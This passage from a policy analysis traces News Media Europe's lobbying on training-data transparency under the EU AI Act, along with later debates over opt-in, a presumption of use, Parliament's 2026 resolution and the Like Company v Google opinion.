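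The best evidence for influence is the change from copyrighted works, in Parliament's clause, to all training content, which the signatories wanted. But Communia and Creative Commons had asked for the same change in October. Negotiators could also have adopted it because, as Quintais had argued, providers could not reliably identify every copyrighted work.

The final text is closer to Communia and Creative Commons' position than to the press organisations'. The negotiators did not require an itemised list and left the details to the AI Office, as those two groups had wanted. This does not prove that they persuaded anybody either. Resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since by that measure groups that opposed the letter's central demand would deserve more credit than the press organisations. The copyright policy duty is even weaker evidence of the letter's influence, because the letter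 did not request one.

Open Future, a digital policy organisation, says in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the 2025 template follows the categories of data sources the organisation had proposed, but complains that the Commission watered down the detail. The letter's most distinctive proposal, that AI systems "automatically record" everything fed into them, has no counterpart in either copyright duty.

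The published record of the negotiations does not establish whether the letter influenced the text. The draft that POLITICO obtained shows what the negotiators had agreed by December, but not who proposed it. Successive drafts from the autumn could show whether the scope changed before or after the letter arrived. Benifei's remarks in November concern where to put the rules on foundation models, not what publishers wanted. The register entry for NME's meeting with Jourová's cabinet does not connect the meeting to any change in the text.

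EMMA and ENPA, the letter's other publisher signatories, called the result of the trilogues disappointing in their *EMMA ENPA Press release on Artificial Intelligence Act*. This suggests that the lobby did not get what it asked for, though it may still have had some influence.

NME and its allies may instead have helped to prevent a worse result. Pressure from publishers could have made it harder for Parliament to give up the summary when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules. This is more plausible than the letter having supplied the wording of Article 53, but NME's contribution is difficult to separate from that of the creative workers' organisations that called for strong record-keeping on 23 November. Parliament had also voted for the summary in June, so it had its own reasons to hold out.

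## News Media Europe's response to the final text

NME publicly supported the final Act, even though its requirements fell well short of the complete record that the press organisations had requested. On 1 February 2024, the day before the member states' ambassadors voted on the text, NME joined more than 200 creative and cultural organisations in urging them to approve it. The *Joint statement* (Society of Audiovisual Authors, 2024) described the duties on general-purpose AI models as "light-touch" and as "a minimum basis to build on".

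In its blog post of 5 February, News Media Europe also called the duties "light-touch" and described the deal as "a necessary and timely first step". It wanted the EU to enforce the Act and then deal with matters outside it, such as copyright, liability and competition. When Parliament approved the Act on 13 March, NME and its allies thanked MEPs for supporting rightsholders. Their *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* asked for a template that would let rightsholders enforce their rights, and for a formal and direct role in drafting it. They also counted providers' mandatory technical documentation among rightsholders' new tools, although Article 53 gives newspapers no access to it.

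EMMA and ENPA's *Agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a December 2023 release issued without NME, was much harsher in tone. The two associations regretted that the EU had fallen short of a "very basic safeguard". They wanted it to introduce a "general and comprehensive documentation requirement" without further delay, essentially the same demand as in the press letter.

NME's partners EMMA and ENPA also signed the February appeal, according to the list in CEPIC's *EU AI ACT Statement* (2024), which makes a split between them and NME less likely. In less than two months, they went from regretting the deal to asking governments to approve it. NME's archive contains no comparable complaint from December. NME may have been less disappointed than its partners, or it may have left the criticism to them.

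### Why support a weaker text?

None of these texts explains why NME backed a law that gave it less than it had asked for. The simplest inference is that the realistic alternative was worse. France and Germany had been pressing for looser rules until shortly before the vote, and if the law had been rejected, publishers could have lost the summary as well as any hope of a record.

NME also had reason to think it could still win more for publishers. In its February 2024 principles, it called on the AI Office to use the summary template to give publishers a "clear and granular indication" of the content that developers exploited. If NME hoped to help write the template, it had little to gain from denouncing the law that required it. A new Commission, due later that year, could also propose changes to copyright law itself.

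The blog post, which NME wrote alone, was as mild as the coalition's wording. This counts against the possibility that the coalition's wording was a compromise and that NME would have been more critical on its own.

### Permission and payment

With the blog post, NME published its eight principles, which covered transparency, disinformation, liability for AI output, competition, creators' rights, opt-in, fair remuneration and piracy. Several went well beyond the press letter. NME wanted AI companies to pay for past as well as future use of articles, and asked lawmakers to ban scraping from pirate websites. It also suggested a "know your sources" duty, modelled on rules that make businesses check who their customers are.

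NME's position on permission was not entirely consistent. In its fifth principle, it said the Copyright Directive already obliges AI companies to seek authorisation from rightsholders. In its sixth, it asked for text and data mining to be opt-in instead of opt-out, which would be unnecessary if the fifth were right. NME may have included the sixth as a fallback in case the courts read the mining exception broadly.

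In April 2024, News Media Europe (NME) turned the principles into legislative proposals. Its *Copyright recommendations for the next European Commission (2024-2029)* called the AI Act "a very good first step, yet insufficient" and supported a "targeted reopening" of the Copyright Directive, provided the changes improved rightsholders' position.

The April version of opt-in was narrower than February's because it covered only press publications. Newspapers would be protected from commercial mining by default. NME also wanted a guarantee that platforms would not retaliate by making news sites less visible. Fear of such retaliation had made publishers reluctant to opt out.

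NME asked for AI companies to make payment offers within clear deadlines. It also wanted binding arbitration between publishers and platforms if negotiations failed. It pointed to Australia, where the threat of arbitration had led to 30 agreements in a year, and to Denmark, where Meta and TikTok refused to negotiate, so there was nothing to mediate. Neither example is about AI training, but both support NME's point that a right to payment does little for publishers if the other side can refuse to negotiate.

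### Who has to prove what

The most far-reaching recommendation was a legal presumption that copyrighted works had been used in AI models. NME wanted to add it to the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, and noted that the Danish government had already endorsed the idea.

If the newspaper that opted out in March sues a company that collected training data from January to June, it currently has to prove that the company used its articles. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that claimants can usually prove this only if their work is recognisable in the model's output. A model may never reproduce an ordinary local news report closely enough for it to be recognised.

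With a presumption, the court would assume that the company had used the articles unless the company showed otherwise. The company could try to do so with a complete log of the domains it had scraped, and without one it would probably lose on this point. The presumption would therefore give developers a strong reason to keep the kind of log that the press organisations had failed to get the Act to require.

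A developer that used a newspaper's articles may not have infringed copyright, since it may have copied them lawfully before the newspaper opted out. NME's proposal addresses this by making the developer prove that it did not infringe or that it had a licence, so it would also have to show when it copied the articles. If the EU introduced opt-in as well, the developer would need the newspaper's consent regardless of the date.

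The main objection is that a developer that never used the newspaper would have to prove that it hadn't. Even a full list of domains would not rule out copies of the articles on other websites or in someone else's dataset. A large company could afford the records and the lawyers, while a start-up that had trained on a public dataset might pay to settle a weak claim. The burden depends largely on the drafting, since a presumption that developers can avoid by disclosing their sources is far less onerous than one that always applies.

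### The case for keeping the opt-out

Opt-in would spare publishers the work of reserving their rights, but it would be hard to apply to the whole web. A developer that scrapes 2 million domains can check their crawler instructions automatically, but it cannot negotiate an agreement with every site owner, and many owners who have no objection to mining would never answer a request. NME's restriction to press publications makes the task more manageable, though a developer would still have to decide which websites count as press and contact all of them.

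Developers would probably sign agreements with the largest publishers and skip the rest. That would do little for small regional newspapers, or for small AI companies that couldn't afford the licences. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, raised a similar concern about a pending court case between a Hungarian publisher and Google. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service. The society doubted that this would resolve how creators give consent or how revenue is distributed.

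The opt-out works as a bargaining tool only if publishers can bear the consequences of using it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain. This is a serious weakness of the opt-out, but opt-in would not remove it. A newspaper that depends on a company's search engine for readers may feel unable to refuse when that company asks for consent. NME seems to have recognised this, because it asked for protection against retaliation alongside opt-in. That protection, together with an opt-out that works reliably on crawlers, would solve much of the publishers' problem without changing the default.

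### NME rejects the code and the template

News Media Europe supported the Act but objected to how the Commission implemented it. On 27 March 2025, it said publishers were "deeply concerned" about the third draft of the code of practice. The next day it published a joint statement in which a wider coalition of rightsholders said the draft contravened EU law.

The Commission published the training summary template that July. Van Wijk said the Commission could have set a global precedent for transparency, but "it blinked". NME wanted providers to disclose every domain they had scraped and which datasets they had licensed. It also wanted them to answer rightsholders' requests by a deadline or face penalties.

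These demands were much more modest than the 2023 letter's request for a record of all content. NME's claim that companies could avoid disclosure "entirely" by invoking trade secrets weakened its case, because it is hard to reconcile with the mandatory list of top domains. NME's complaint about the domains outside the top 10% was fair.

On 30 July News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) condemned the code, the template and the Commission's guidelines as a "betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". The coalition said rightsholders had participated extensively and in good faith in the process. In March 2024 they had asked for a role in drafting the template, and they were able to comment at length, but the Commission did not give them the result they wanted.

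By March 2026, News Media Europe (NME) was arguing in its *Digital Fitness check* (2026) that if the Act could not provide meaningful transparency, publishers should at least be able to rely on a presumption that AI companies had used their content. In April 2024, NME had expected the Act's transparency duties to make this presumption possible. The later argument makes more sense, because a publisher needs a presumption most when a developer has disclosed little.

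The same paper calls the records that data protection law requires publishers to keep "excessively time consuming" and says they achieve little in practice. AI developers could make the same complaint about the much larger record that NME had wanted from them. NME would presumably answer that the burden should reflect the risk, a principle it defends throughout the paper, but it has not shown how that would work for a small AI company.

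### Parliament adopts the presumption

Parliament took up the idea on 10 March 2026. Its non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), called on the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that AI companies had used protected works.

Parliament's presumption is milder than NME's because it would apply only where a company had not fully met the resolution's transparency obligations. It would cover live retrieval as well as training. An AI provider that lost in court would pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs, which could matter a great deal to a small newspaper deciding whether to sue.

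The transparency obligations are demanding. The preamble calls for an itemised list of every piece of copyrighted content used for training, and for detailed records of crawling where a system retrieves material live. These requirements are much closer to the press letter than anything in Article 53 is. Quintais's objection to itemised lists of copyrighted works is relevant here too. The presumption could apply even to a company that made an honest but incomplete list.

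Parliament said press publishers must have "full control" over the use of their content, but it based this control on a working right to exclude that content and did not endorse opt-in for training. It wanted express consent only for uses beyond training, such as live retrieval. It supported a licensing framework and asked the Commission to look for a way to pay for past use, but rejected a flat-rate licence for all training.

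News Media Europe, EMMA and ENPA jointly welcomed the resolution the same day and called on the Commission to act swiftly. Parliament had left the Commission some discretion, however, by asking it first to assess whether the existing rules were adequate.

### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice was less encouraging for NME. The claimant, Like Company, runs several Hungarian websites and sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It alleged that Google had trained the underlying models on its articles and reproduced the articles in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed how the Court should rule. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

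Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relied on a special right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and Szpunar did not regard training as online use.

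NME's presumption is meant to solve the lack of evidence. Even with a presumption, though, this part of the case would still have failed, because the press publishers' right would not have covered training. A newspaper in the same position would need to rely on the copyright in its articles.

Szpunar also took the view, in case the Court wanted to address the mining exception, that the exception as a general rule allows AI companies to use protected works for training. If the Court agrees, NME will find it hard to maintain that the Copyright Directive already requires developers to ask permission, and publishers who have not opted out will depend on a change in the law. But Szpunar cautioned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

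Szpunar's position on chatbot answers was better for publishers. A chatbot reporting that a town council has approved a new bridge uses only a fact, and the press publishers' right does not protect facts. If it retrieves a newspaper's article and repeats the wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original, it may infringe the right. He also thought it mattered whether the chatbot had bypassed a paywall. The provider would be responsible if such uses were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them.

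The Court may have other opportunities to rule on training. Quintais notes in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) that Hungarian courts have referred two more cases about generative AI and copyright.

### Governments ask for new rules

Two weeks after the opinion, Germany and ten other member states urged the Commission to propose new copyright legislation for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, instead counted fifteen states, including France, Poland and Spain, at the culture ministers' meeting on 20 November, and Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) gave thirteen in early December.

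The French and German governments want AI companies to pay rightsholders fairly. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, also asked for more transparency about training data and better enforcement. Publishers nearly lost the training summary in 2023 because of France and Germany, but both governments now support them. Hesse notes that AI companies will face no new duties unless the Commission proposes a law and the EU adopts it.

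Germany has also suggested a way to avoid the problem of proof. Under its unpublished proposal, AI providers would have to pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work. Cornelißen reports that the justice minister wants them to pay even if nobody can recognise a particular work in the output. A newspaper might then be paid without proving that a company had used its articles, and without needing NME's presumption. But unlike opt-in, payment alone would not let the newspaper refuse the use of its articles.
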